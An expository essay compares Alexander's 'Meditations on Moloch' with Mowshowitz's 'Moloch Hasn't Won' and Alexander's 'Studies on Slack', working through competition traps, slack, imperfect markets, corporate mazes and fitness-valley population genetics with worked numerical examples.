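# Two replies to "Meditations on Moloch": Zvi Mowshowitz's "Moloch Hasn't Won" and Scott Alexander's "Studies on Slack"

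## The argument about Moloch and the idea of slack

"Meditations on Moloch" is a long essay by Scott Alexander about competition. Alexander, an American psychiatrist who then wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, argues that intense enough competition, if unchecked, destroys everything people value except what helps them compete. He calls this pressure Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice who stands for modern civilization in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI, lists the essay, dated 30 July 2014, on *Eldritch Analogies*, its page for texts that name impersonal forces after gods.

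Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger in the same circle, replied on 28 December 2019 with *Moloch Hasn't Won*, arguing that real competition is mostly imperfect and that much of what people value has come through it. Alexander followed on 12 May 2020 with *Studies on Slack*, arguing that moderate competition can produce stronger competitors than fierce competition does. He took the word "slack" from Mowshowitz, who gave it a special meaning in a short 2017 post, but the two use it slightly differently.

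### How the trap works

Alexander describes multipolar traps, in which each of several competitors must sacrifice something valuable or lose to those who do, so that all end up worse off even if none of them wants that result. In his starkest example, which builds on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a country has two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. The system could last even if every citizen hated it, because the others would kill the first person to stop. Alexander portrays such a system as a god mainly to emphasize that it has no will.

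He spreads the general argument over fourteen examples. Put as premises, it comes to this:

1. Agents of some kind (firms, states, politicians, animals) compete for something, and the losers shrink or disappear.
2. Now and then a chance comes up to give away some other value in return for an advantage.
3. Agents who take the chance displace agents who refuse it. Once all the survivors have taken it, nobody is ahead any more, but the value is gone.
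4. New chances keep coming, above all because technology creates them.

Conclusion: unless something interferes, competition eventually strips out every value that an agent can trade for an advantage.

The purest example is an island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty to eat and spend their spare time on art. Their descendants multiply until the island can feed no more, and then some of each generation starve. One sect gives up art to look for food. Slightly fewer of its members die, so after enough generations there are no artists left, and any sect that revives art dies out. A sect that limits its births or rations the island's nuts dies out too.

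Alexander does not think all competition is like this. He puts ten of his examples, among them arms races, sweatshops and cancer, in a class where refusing the sacrifice means elimination. In the other four (education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress), the competition is weaker. Nobody sinks to subsistence, but everyone keeps wasting resources because no single participant gains by stopping. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first premise and on how quickly and reliably the losers disappear, since an agent that can turn down a small advantage and survive preserves the value.

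### A lake with a thousand fish farms

One of the fourteen examples uses numbers. Alexander took it from his own *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a critique of free-market politics that he wrote around 2012 and reposted in 2017. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run.

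If *k* farms run without a filter, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*. Alexander gives the figures for 0, 1, 400 and 1,000 unfiltered farms. The other rows and the totals follow by the same arithmetic.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Total for the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
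| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

A farmer who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra waste. Every farmer therefore has a reason to switch off, because the gain is $299 however many others have already done it. But each time one does, the farmers as a group lose $1,000 and save only $300. Once more than 300 farms stop filtering, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered.

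Steve, the farmer who defects first in the story, sees this happen and proposes a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999 against his neighbors' $699, and the pact collapses. Retaliation doesn't help, because a neighbor who switches off a filter to punish Mike costs him only $1 a month and earns $299 by doing so, so nobody can tell punishment from ordinary defection. Dividing the lake into private plots fails too, because waste drifts across the boundaries. Steve can solve the problem by crowning himself King of the Lake and threatening anyone without a filter. On these figures, a fine of $300 a month would be enough.

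Alexander expects the objection that real people would simply keep the pact. He answers with the northern cod fishery off Canada, where fishermen could see the collapse coming but none would cut his catch and leave the fish to the others. This is a fair example of the trap, but one fishery can't show how often people fall into it.

The farmers and the rats reach the same result through different mechanisms. The filters can disappear without any farm going bankrupt, because the owners see Steve's profits and copy him. A filter user only starts to lose money once more than 700 others have defected. Among the rats, art vanishes without any rat choosing to give it up, because the artists leave fewer descendants. Alexander moves freely between the two mechanisms, but they call for different remedies. A farmer who cares about clean water can decide to pay for it and will stay in business for quite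 a while, whereas a rat with the same scruples dies.

### Four reasons the worst has not happened

Taken alone, the argument implies that art should already have disappeared. Alexander gives four reasons why it hasn't. He calls three of them "bad", because he expects technology to undo them, and the fourth "good".

The first of the bad reasons is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat until enough others arrive. Alexander thinks humanity is in a similar period, which the economist Robin Hanson has called the dream time. Wealth has grown faster than population, so people can spend effort on music or philosophy without a leaner rival wiping them out.

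Physical limits also help, because cruelty is not always profitable. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slaveholders often paid wages and let slaves buy their freedom, since nobody can supervise skilled work with a whip. By Moes's account, similar arrangements kept appearing in the American South, but officials suppressed them. This example fits awkwardly with Alexander's larger scheme, because competition was pushing toward the milder system while government coordination kept the harsher one in place.

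Many contests also reward giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia may be in a life-and-death struggle with its rivals, but it cannot let quality fall too far or Americans will stop buying, and it cannot let wages fall too far or nobody will pick the beans. Alexander considers this arrangement valuable and very fragile. A pesticide that raises yields but makes customers sick will spread if customers do not know about it. A surplus of workers lets the owner cut pay. The arrangement never protected rare birds on the land, since neither the buyers nor the pickers need them.

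He argues that technology weakens all of these defenses. A robot that picks coffee needs no wage, food or sleep, so the owner no longer has a reason to care what the human pickers want. The human population grows slowly because a pregnancy takes nine months and a child needs about eighteen years of care. Software minds that could copy themselves would face neither delay, and could use up any surplus almost as soon as it appeared.

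He argues this by example, but his examples don't all support the same conclusion. The Quiverfull movement, a group of American Christians who aim for very large families, calculated that a sect with 2 percent of the population and eight children per couple would make up half the country within three generations if everyone else had two. But Alexander also cites a figure from the movement's own writing that 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, only 1.6 of a couple's eight children stay on average, so the sect shrinks unless it gains converts. Alexander accepts this but finds it only partly reassuring, because ideas also compete, and the ones that spread best need not be true or good for anyone.

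The remaining defense is coordination, by which Alexander means an agreement plus some way of enforcing it. Governments, guilds, religions and groups of friends who shun cheaters all have both. Coordination changes the incentives themselves, while a surplus or a physical limit only happens to weaken them. Better technology can also strengthen coordination, for instance by helping people find one another and organize.

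Yet he does not trust existing coordination. Officials compete for votes and promotions and fall into traps of their own. A country that withdraws from the competition still has to keep out foreign armies, goods and ideas, which becomes increasingly difficult. He considers monarchy, on the theory that a king has already won every contest and so does not respond to incentives, but backs away from the idea because a king may also be a Stalin. Readers on LessWrong made the better objection that a monarch constantly competes to keep the loyalty of generals and courtiers.

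Since coordination works only for a side that holds most of the force, Alexander concludes that it can last only if it covers everything. He proposes a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition permanently. The same technology with other values would be the final trap. He represents human values with another god, Elua, who stands for art, love and community and has somehow survived so far. Mowshowitz summarizes this argument in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, calls Alexander's list of four incomplete, and asks how Elua has survived.

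### Slack, for a person and for a system

Part of Mowshowitz's answer depends on the concept of slack, which he uses in the 2019 series without defining it. In "Slack" (2017) he had defined it as "the absence of binding constraints on behavior." A person with slack has a margin for error and can turn down a bad deal and wait for a better one, try things that may not work, plan years ahead, or do something for fun. Mowshowitz also gives slack moral weight, because it makes it easier for people to be honest and stand by their friends. Those without it tend to lose still more, since desperation leads to bad trades.

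Slack is also an older technical term in project management, where it means the time by which a task can run late without delaying anything else. Queueing theory shows why such a margin is worth having. In the standard model of a single server with random arrivals and random job lengths, the average time a job spends in the system is the average working time divided by 1 − *u*, where *u* is the share of time the server is busy. At 60 percent load a one-hour job takes 2.5 hours on average, at 80 percent it takes five, and at 95 percent it takes twenty. One reader of the 2017 post proposed 60 percent as the best load for nearly any system, including people. The formula contains no such threshold, but it does show that delays grow faster and faster as load approaches 100 percent.

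Mowshowitz was most worried about social pressure to give up slack. Friends and colleagues tell a person with spare money that they "can afford it", and anyone with free time gets more work, so everybody learns to look busy and broke. His example is Maya Millennial, a character he borrowed from another essay. People in her world compete to show that they have no slack, and she must spend every free hour and dollar on appearing successful because visible slack would look like a lack of commitment.

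In *Studies on Slack*, Alexander applies the concept to the environment rather than the person. He begins with an imaginary planet of eyeless animals. An eye has three parts, which must evolve in order. Each part increases the food an animal needs by 1 percent, and none is useful without the other two. Whether an animal with one part lives long enough to have descendants with all three depends on how strong the competition is. Slack here means the absence of competition on the planet, whether or not any animal feels relaxed.

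The two meanings overlap, since competition often creates binding constraints, but a person or firm can have slack in one sense and not the other. Mowshowitz's examples of people without slack include a parent working around the clock to cure a daughter's cancer, who has no rival. A rich firm in a fiercely competitive market can have plenty of room to maneuver until its reserves run out. The advice also differs, in that Mowshowitz tells people to guard their slack and fight to get it back, while Alexander treats slack as something a system can have too much of as well as too little.

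### What makes a constraint bind

Readers of the 2017 post complained that its definition of slack sounded like a synonym for freedom. A later LessWrong post, "Another Look at 'Slack'", takes up that complaint and condenses a 14,000-word article in a philosophy journal. According to a note, the article lists "ZM and SS" as authors to credit them for the core ideas. The initials apparently refer to Mowshowitz and Alexander, whose full name is Scott Alexander Siskind. The note adds that they do not necessarily endorse the whole refinement.

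The post keeps Mowshowitz's definition and explains the word "binding". A law against sleeping under bridges applies to rich and poor alike, but it does not bind the rich because their houses act as a buffer against it. Options can also keep a constraint from binding, as when someone who learns a trade no longer has to accept the only employer in town. Political philosophers mostly ask which constraints other people impose when they discuss freedom. Slack depends on the room left after all constraints interact, including illness, deadlines and promises a person made willingly.

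This also explains how slack can come in degrees even though it is an absence. The post compares it to a hole, which is empty but can be larger or smaller depending on what surrounds it. One very tight constraint can leave less room than a dozen loose ones, and extra resources add no slack unless they loosen the binding constraint. More money does not help a parent who is short of time unless it can free up some hours.

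Removing a constraint can also leave people with less slack, if it opens a new way to compete that everyone then has to use. Alexander described such a case in 2014, though without using the word "slack". When families bid against each other for houses near good schools, a second income gives a family an advantage only until every family has one. They then have the same houses as before, but have lost their evenings and their financial cushion. A ban on second jobs would give them back that time. The King of the Lake's rule similarly forbids the most profitable thing any one fish farmer could do, and leaves each of them with $700 a month to spend as they like.

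## Mowshowitz: competition is imperfect, so much of value survives

Mowshowitz accepts that multipolar traps exist and that some are terrible, but he objects to the despair people draw from them. He argues that if competitors had to make every sacrifice that brings an advantage, ordinary life would already contain very little worth having, yet it contains a great deal. He set out the case in *Immoral Mazes*, a series of seventeen posts begun in December 2019. *Moloch Hasn't Won* was the first post after the introduction, and two posts about markets followed within days.

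### Answers to the examples

Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's examples briefly. People do not keep finding poison in coffee. Most countries spend a tolerable share of their income on their armed forces, and the United States has complained for years that Europe and Japan spend too little. Scientists have responded to bad statistics by exposing results that fail to replicate and by raising their standards. In a dollar auction, the runner-up must also pay, so two bidders can end up offering far more than a dollar for a dollar. Anyone could make money by running one, yet they are not common online.

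He also responds to a LessWrong commenter's example of a king with five districts and twenty competent managers who trust one another. The king could post four managers to each district, so that every district could cope with trouble, or send ten or fifteen of them to conquer five more districts. The commenter thought the king had to choose conquest, because otherwise an empire that did would outcompete him. Mowshowitz replies that kingdoms don't reliably expand to their breaking points. He mostly concedes ("Can't win them all") the example of the US Congress.

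Mowshowitz gives no figures for these answers, and some are weak. Alexander argues that farmers displaced foragers who may have lived better. Mowshowitz replies that foragers never fully died out and that farming worked out in the end, but a few surviving bands are hardly evidence against Alexander's claim. Other answers may describe forms of coordination, which Alexander had already listed as a restraint. Europe and Japan can spend little on defense partly because they are allied with the United States, and food regulators help keep poison out of coffee. Still, the answers show that sacrifice is much less automatic than a reader of Alexander's fourteen examples might suppose.

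### The argument from surviving value

The next post, *Perfect Competition*, makes the central argument. Perfect competition destroys everything except what competitors compete on. Plenty of valuable things remain, so competition must be imperfect.

The argument is valid, so it depends on its first premise. Pursuing anything besides winning uses time, money or some other resource. A competitor with no margin who spends resources this way falls behind, so as pressure rises, competitors have to give up one value after another. Mowshowitz adds the idea, common on LessWrong, that human values are fragile, so losing a single essential one, such as consciousness, could make everything that remained worthless.

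He called this premise "mathematically true", and one reader stopped reading the series at about that point because no proof followed. Mowshowitz answered that he had meant it was true by definition. But the premise does not follow from the textbook definition. In the textbook market, price falls to marginal cost and firms earn no economic profit, which means only that the owners earn no more than their money and labor would earn elsewhere. A baker with zero economic profit still earns an income and can spend it on music. Customers also keep the difference between what the bread is worth to them and what they pay. Several LessWrong readers made similar objections.

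Mowshowitz replied that he was describing a whole world of such markets, including the labor market, in which conditions never change. Interchangeable workers would then bid one another's wages down to subsistence. Nobody could afford leisure or children, because someone willing to do without them would take the job. His critics answered that wages stay at subsistence only if people have more children whenever their incomes rise, and for about two centuries richer people have tended to have fewer. He eventually conceded that his model was not the standard one and contained more unstated assumptions than he had realized. At the end of the series he wrote that he would look for an entirely different approach if he were starting again.

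So the premise holds only if the population grows until it has used up any surplus, which is true of the rats on Alexander's island but not of a modern bakery's customers. The conclusion about real markets still doesn't depend on the premise, because anyone can check directly whether those markets are perfectly competitive.

### A farmers' market against the textbook

The textbook conditions for perfect competition are many buyers and sellers, identical goods that cost every producer the same to make, free entry and exit, full information, a single price, costless movement of goods and inputs, and no restrictions on trade. If any one of these fails, price need not fall to marginal cost.

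In *Imperfect Competition* (2019), Mowshowitz's main example of imperfect competition is farmers' markets. He describes farmers selling to New Yorkers from stalls a few blocks from several supermarkets, usually at higher prices. After he had chosen this example, he searched Google for an example of perfect competition, and the top result offered farmers' markets as a nearly perfect one.

| Textbook condition | At the farmers' market |
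|---|---|
| Identical goods | Cider varies by batch and season, and buyers must taste it to judge it |
| Full information for buyers | Stalls bring different goods on no known schedule and often sell out |
| Full information for sellers | Growers learn what people will pay only by trying, and price experiments can cost them goodwill |
| Free entry | A newcomer needs enough land, a way of getting goods to market and time to build a reputation |
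| Equal costs | Soil, tools and skills differ from farm to farm |
| Costless transport | Nearby farms have a large advantage, and distant ones go to other markets |

A constructed example shows how one failure of perfect competition can keep price above cost. Suppose a jug of cider costs $8 to produce. If all cider were the same and buyers knew every price, a stall charging $9 would sell nothing. But suppose ciders differ, and finding another equally good one takes ten minutes of tasting. Any buyer who values those ten minutes at more than a dollar will stay with the familiar stall, so it can keep charging $9.

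The extra dollar gives the farmer some slack. A farmer who loves plum tomatoes can grow them even if another crop would pay better. A gifted cheesemaker who is hopeless at setting prices can stay in business, and no boss or shareholder will demand better pricing. Many customers also pay more because they like the farmer or want to support local growers.

Even supermarkets, which come much closer to perfect competition, fall well short of it. Mowshowitz found identical packages of Kerrygold butter at $3.19, about $3.79 and roughly $4.49 in three Manhattan stores within a few blocks of each other. Shoppers buy a whole basket at a convenient store, so a store can sell some items cheaply to attract them and charge more for others. This is good evidence of imperfect competition, but it doesn't show that anything valuable survives as a result, since the most expensive store may simply be keeping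 the extra $1.30.

Brendan Long, a LessWrong commenter, made roughly this complaint. He thought Mowshowitz had listed bad things, such as poor information and costly transport, and called them good because they let sellers charge more. He also argued that if the workers owned Alexander's sweatshop, whose owner cannot raise wages without going bankrupt, they still couldn't raise their own pay, because rival firms would undercut them. They would leave for better work if they could, so in his view the problem is either that something stops them from moving or that no better work exists. He argued that people escaped that kind of poverty by producing more rather than by competing less.

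Mowshowitz agreed that each imperfection makes a market less efficient, but replied that inefficiency can also make room for kinds of value and production that could not exist without it. One example is improvement. *Perfect Competition* points out that sellers of identical goods do not compete to make better or different ones. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related argument, quoted in Econlib's *Friedrich Hayek on Industrial Organization, Competition, and Monopoly*, that firms often improve their methods because the first to do so earns a temporary profit. That profit would disappear if rivals could copy every improvement at once. This weakens Long's objection, since some of the extra production that he credits for ending poverty came from firms chasing such profits.

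### Competition in which everyone loses

Under perfect competition, producers at least break even, because those who lose money leave. Mowshowitz coined the term "super-perfect competition" for markets that are close to perfect competition but lack free entry and exit. In these markets, producers produce more than they can sell at a price that covers their costs, so they lose money, and they cannot easily leave.

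As a constructed example, suppose a new market will be worth $30 million to the one company that survives in it, and nothing to the others. Each company must spend $10 million to enter, which it can't recover. If *n* equally matched companies enter, each has an expected profit of (30/*n* − 10) million dollars. Two entrants can expect to gain $5 million each, and three break even on average. But if five enter, perhaps because each expected fewer rivals, they spend a total of $50 million competing for $30 million and lose an average of $4 million each.

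The companies may then keep spending. Suppose another year in the race costs each company $2 million, after which one of the five will win. Each company can't recover its original $10 million, so it compares the extra $2 million with a one-in-five chance of $30 million, worth $6 million, and stays. All five reason the same way, and their total spending rises to $60 million. The dollar auction works by the same logic, and Mowshowitz also cites ride-hailing companies and, at some times in the past, airlines.

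Customers enjoy low prices while this lasts. Afterwards, only one or a few sellers may remain, with little competition to hold prices down. Restaurants only partly fit this description. Too many people open them, often for love rather than money, and leaving the business is expensive, so many owners struggle to make any profit. But an excellent restaurant can charge more than its rivals, and often charges less than it could.

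### Why people help the trap along

Competition can become closer to perfect because people believe it already is. Mowshowitz compares this with a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a fixed number of times. In each round, a player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, since there is no later round to reward it. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People who expect competition to eliminate every surplus may likewise give up on honesty or long-term investment before any competitor forces them to.

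Mowshowitz also makes a stranger claim, that giving up slack and everything of value is almost never even slightly more efficient, and that people usually do it so that others will notice. He calls those who reward such sacrifices Moloch's Army. He acknowledges that he has not yet justified this claim and that doing so would take at least a whole post. Two years after the series, he said he still owed readers that post.

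A year after the first posts, he published part of the idea in *Motive Ambiguity*. In one example, a factory manager can choose between two production methods that cost the same, one of which will probably poison the local water. The manager chooses the dirty method, though it saves no money, because choosing the clean one might suggest a conscience, and superiors want allies who care only about the quarterly numbers. In a milder example, a person takes a spouse to a restaurant that only the spouse likes instead of one they both like, to make it plain that the choice was for the spouse's sake.

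If this happens often, much of the damage comes from displays of loyalty, and ending them would not make anyone less efficient. Alexander could reply that such displays are just another trap, with promotion as the prize. The larger problem is that they may not be common. One reviewer on LessWrong thought pointless destruction was a poor signal, since onlookers might blame the poisoned water on incompetence. Another found the dinner believable but considered it an ordinary costly gesture, and wanted real cases of displays that harm other people. Mowshowitz discussed the poisoned river again in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023), but still as a hypothetical.

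### Collapse and replacement

Mowshowitz also answers the prediction that competitors will eventually sacrifice everything. He argues that a system in which they do becomes unstable. Its members no longer maintain roads, raise enough children or enforce the norms they all depend on, because each of those takes resources now and brings benefits later. Eventually an unexpected shock makes the weakened system collapse, and something new with more slack replaces it. He thinks companies and civilizations both follow this cycle, which would explain how most existing institutions can be getting worse while life as a whole improves.

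This is a real challenge to Alexander's extrapolation, which tends to hold everything fixed except the competitors. On the island of rats, no disaster strikes a sect that has used up its reserves. A drought every few years might favor a sect that stored nuts, though not necessarily one that made art.

One LessWrong commenter similarly argued that shocks also select among societies, and in time could favor one that gives up much of what people value in return for resilience. Only the kinds of slack that help in an emergency would then be safe. Other readers pointed out that relying on collapse as a safeguard is grim for the people who live through it. Mowshowitz accepts that collapse hurts, but he worries more about governments and powerful organizations preventing it. When an institution becomes too big to fail, it keeps decaying and nothing replaces it. His theory requires failing systems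 to give way to better ones fairly often, but he offers no data on how often they do.

### Mazes inside companies

The series takes its name from *Moral Mazes*, a 1988 book in which Robert Jackall described the lives of managers in large American corporations. Higher-level managers commonly spent twelve to fourteen hours a day at the office. Mowshowitz wondered why these managers were so badly off when most people were not, and concluded that they had lost the protections a farmer at a market stall still has.

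Mowshowitz condenses his explanation in *Mazes Sequence Summary*, where he treats the managers as sellers of a nearly identical product. There are more managers seeking promotion than positions to fill. Above a certain level, everyone assumes that the candidates are equally competent, so good work no longer sets anybody apart. They compete instead on political skill and visible devotion to getting ahead. A manager with a demanding family or a religious scruple looks like an unreliable ally. Those who give up such things win promotion and then favor people like themselves, so the pattern spreads.

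Readers questioned whether the managers cannot leave. One argued that years of past effort are a sunk cost, and that the friends and salary a manager would lose are ordinary benefits of the job. Mowshowitz answered that managers' skills and connections are worth little elsewhere, and that they have trained themselves to find leaving painful. The critic accepted only this training as a barrier specific to this kind of work. Other readers who knew large companies well said the description did not match their experience. Mowshowitz acknowledged that he had no studies, and relied on Jackall's interviews, his own experience and accounts from people he knew.

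Some readers took the theory to mean that companies should compete less. Long objected that this would be exactly wrong, because a company with few rivals can survive more internal politics, while restaurants face fierce competition and rarely turn into mazes. Mowshowitz replied that he had never proposed it, and that the harmful competition is among managers for advancement. His remedies include fewer levels of hierarchy, an end to corporate welfare and perhaps the breakup of large corporations. Several of these would expose companies to more outside competition.

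### Other explanations, and the long run

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* offers a simpler explanation for why value survives, which is that people are not completely selfish. This may matter more than imperfect markets. The essay suggests that assuming 95 percent of behavior is selfish, instead of 100 percent, would go most of the way toward a happier conclusion.

A LessWrong reviewer of the series attributed the survival of value to predictable retaliation. Suppose two identical sellers share the coffee market, and either could cut costs by using something poisonous. If each knows the other would immediately do the same, neither starts, because the advantage wouldn't last and both would end up with worse coffee and lower prices. On this account, well-informed, predictable competitors can protect value, and imperfections in competition put it at risk.

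Alexander's fish farms show what this would require. A farmer who stops filtering gains $299 in the first month, but if everyone else then stops for good, that farmer loses $700 in every later month. Under that threat, anyone who values a dollar next month at more than about 30 cents today should keep filtering. But a single farmer who ignores the threat, or whose filter breaks, would lead all the others to stop and ruin the whole lake. The reviewer recognized that unpredictable competitors would wreck the arrangement, so it is more plausible for two coffee sellers than for a thousand farms.

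Mowshowitz's account fits better with Nintil's than either does with the reviewer's. A scrupulous coffee seller with no margin goes bankrupt if rivals use a cheap poison that customers cannot detect. A seller with a comfortable margin can refuse to use the poison, but may not want to. Imperfect competition therefore explains how decent people can afford to act decently, but something else must explain why they are decent.

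Alexander's prediction that technology will eventually undo the existing restraints could still be right, since the survival of art and honest coffee today shows only that competition is not yet perfect. Mowshowitz largely agrees. In *Perfect Competition* he allows that the gloomy view may be right in the very long run, given advanced enough technology, but he treats that as a separate problem. In his 2020 summary he writes more bluntly about the destruction of all value, "This hasn't fully happened yet. But it will." He thinks people can escape it only by using the opportunity that technological progress now gives them to stop it.

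His own market examples partly support Alexander's worry. Farmers' markets used to be the normal way to buy food, and supermarkets have mostly replaced them. Mowshowitz can imagine cheaper transport, better information and robots that cook from standard recipes removing many of the remaining differences between sellers. But supermarkets also carry a variety of goods that would have amazed almost any earlier society. Technology removes some of the differences that protect sellers and creates new ones. The example of the same butter selling at three prices doesn't show which happens faster.

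## Alexander: moderate competition can produce stronger competitors

Mowshowitz argues that what people value survives because competition is imperfect, and that better technology could change that. In *Studies on Slack*, Alexander suggests that some of what people value might last because competitors under moderate pressure can develop strengths that they couldn't under fiercer pressure. A group that limits competition among its members may therefore beat a group that doesn't.

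### Three eye parts that are useless alone

Alexander imagines eyeless animals that could evolve an eye with three parts. Each part makes an animal need 1 percent more food, and the parts are useless unless it has all three. An animal with a whole eye would outcompete everything around it. But if the fittest always survive and the least fit always die, any animal with only the first part dies, so eyes never evolve.

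Biologists call such a run of harmful intermediate steps a fitness valley. A population can cross one by luck. For example, a disaster may kill animals regardless of how much they eat, or the few founders of an isolated colony may happen to have the first eye part.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how much luck this takes. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gave the chance that a single new mutation eventually spreads to every member of a population:

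u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Here *N* is the number of breeding animals and *s* is the mutation's advantage, which is negative if the mutation does harm. Carr (2025), in *Probability of fixation u with variable s & N*, gives the same formula and notes that it holds whether *s* is positive or negative. A mutation with no effect has a 1/(2*N*) chance of taking over, since each animal carries two copies of the gene and every copy is equally likely to take over.

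Suppose that eating 1 percent more reduces a mutation's success by 1 percent per generation, so that *s* = −0.01.

| Breeding animals | Chance for the first eye part | Chance for a mutation with no effect | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 in 85 | 1 in 50 | 59% |
| 100 | 1 in 2,650 | 1 in 200 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 12 quintillion | 1 in 2,000 | practically zero |

These figures vary population size, while Alexander discusses the strength of competition, but the two are closely related. Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth (2026) explain in *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* that many evolutionary outcomes depend on population size multiplied by the strength of selection. Compared with a mutation that has no effect, one that lowers fitness by 1 percent among 25 animals is about as serious as one that lowers it by 0.25 percent among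 100.

The formula can also test Alexander's claim that too little competition is bad. We can assume a population of 100 animals in which the third part gives its owner a 10 percent advantage over animals with only two parts. We then weaken or strengthen all selection in proportion and multiply the chances of the three steps at each strength.

| Strength of selection | Cost of each of the first two parts | Advantage of the third | Chance that all three spread, compared with no selection |
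|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| One quarter | 0.25% | 2.5% | 3.3 times |
| One half | 0.5% | 5% | 1.9 times |
| Full | 1% | 10% | 0.2 times |
| Double | 2% | 20% | 0.0005 times |

The best of these levels of selection is in the middle, as Alexander says. Without selection, a finished eye spreads no more easily than any other trait, and with strong selection the first part rarely survives. The exact optimum depends on the assumed numbers, and the calculation covers a single attempt, not how long a population would have to wait for an eye.

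### Finding the way, and a way around

On Alexander's planet, the only route to an eye passes through three known steps. John Wentworth (2020), in *Everyday Lessons from High-Dimensional Optimization*, objects that this leaves out the difficulty of finding the route. A real genome can change in hundreds of thousands of ways at every step. A whole eye is many mutations away, and there are more possible designs at that distance than atoms in the universe, so a population that wanders at random will never find the eye, however weak the competition. He thinks the small benefits of partial eyes matter mainly because they steer evolution toward a whole one.

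Weak selection does not narrow this search, and it lets useless mutations spread as readily as the first eye part. If each of the three steps offered 1,000 mutations that reduced fitness equally, and only one of them led toward an eye, there would be a billion sequences to try.

Wentworth applies the same objection to designing bridges and running companies. The objection is weaker there, because people can often see a promising direction before they get any reward for following it. Alexander cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who pointed out that early sun-centered models of the heavens were much worse than the earth-centered ones. Astronomers kept working on the new models for decades before those models could compete. Extra time helped those astronomers because they already had an idea to develop, and it helps much less when someone has no idea what to build.

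A population can also cross a valley without the harmful form taking over. In a large population, a few animals may carry the first mutation at any given time. Their line will probably die out, but before it does, one of them may produce a descendant with the next mutation. If that mutation completes a useful trait, the trait can spread. Geneticists call this stochastic tunneling.

Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modeled populations that could either gain an immediately useful mutation or go through a harmful one to reach a better combination. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take the immediate gain. Small populations reached the better combination more often because chance mattered more, and very large ones did because some organisms with the harmful mutation acquired the next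 one before the harmful mutation had spread through the population.

Their equations show how much a larger population can help. Suppose the harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1 percent, the finished combination raises it by 10 percent, and each of the two mutations occurs once in 100,000 births. About one in 5,000 of the harmful mutations then starts a line that acquires the second mutation and spreads through the population. If no other useful mutation interferes, this takes about 500,000 generations in a population of 1,000, but only about 5,000 generations in a population of 100,000.

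This is a problem for Alexander's argument, partly because large populations can reach the finished form without luck. Weaker competition across the board also does little to help. If the unfinished form has a fairly large disadvantage, *δ*, the chance of tunneling is roughly 2*μs*/*δ*, where *μ* is the mutation rate and *s* is the advantage of the finished form. Weaker competition shrinks *s* and *δ* together, so the chance stays almost the same. To raise it much, protection would have to favor the unfinished form in particular.

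However, his animals presumably reproduce sexually, so much of the argument still holds. Sex shuffles genes and tends to break up a useful combination before it can spread. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher found in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations* that if this shuffling is frequent and the single mutations are harmful enough, the crossing time grows exponentially with population size, so a large population effectively never crosses.

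Other models of asexual organisms also give Alexander some support. *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes* (Handel and Rozen, 2009) simulated bacteria and found that large populations often got stuck at a mediocre solution, while smaller populations could find better solutions. Alexander suggests that many semi-isolated populations may work better than one uniform level of competition. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) found that dividing a population can significantly speed up the crossing of a fitness valley, but only if each group is small enough for a harmful mutation to take it over by chance.

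### Why no individual can choose slack alone

A species with the right amount of slack would evolve eyes and flourish. But no single animal can create that slack by competing less, because it would leave fewer descendants.

Alexander illustrates the problem with another planet, where a solar flare once an eon kills every animal that lacks a magnetic shield. A shield raises an animal's food needs by 1 percent. If that means 1 percent fewer descendants, and half the animals start with shields, only about one in 23,000 will have one after 1,000 generations, not counting new mutants. When the flare comes, almost all the animals die. The species would be better off accepting the 1 percent loss in exchange for safety, but only individuals reproduce, and between flares the shield does them no good.

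Evolution has nevertheless solved a similar problem inside the body. A cell that divides as fast as it can will outnumber its neighbors, and the result is cancer. Bodies have several defenses. Their cells share nearly all their genes, so they have little to compete over. Damaged cells destroy themselves, the immune system kills others, and most cell lines can divide only a limited number of times. Animals with better defenses leave more offspring, so the defenses improve.

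Alexander generalizes this into what can be called two-layer selection, in which competition between groups favors those whose rules restrain competition among their members. This requires members to have shared rules and some way of punishing those who break them. The rules must also vary between groups and affect which groups survive or are imitated. Foxes that breed until they run out of rabbits have no such rules. The fish farmers had them after Steve became King of the Lake, but nothing in that story gives a king a reason to choose good rules. Competition with other lakes for farmers or customers might give him one.

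The rules need not abolish competition. Alexander cites Sears, the American retailer, whose chief executive Eddie Lampert made its departments trade with one another as if they were separate firms, with bad results. He contrasts this with an imaginary company that pays everyone the same regardless of output. He expects ordinary firms, where people cooperate but also compete for promotion, to do better than both.

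Alexander also expects companies' internal politics to improve over time, since firms full of politicking will lose to firms that reward good work. This is nearly the opposite of Mowshowitz's view of large corporations, though both could be right if large corporations face too little outside competition to suffer for their politics.

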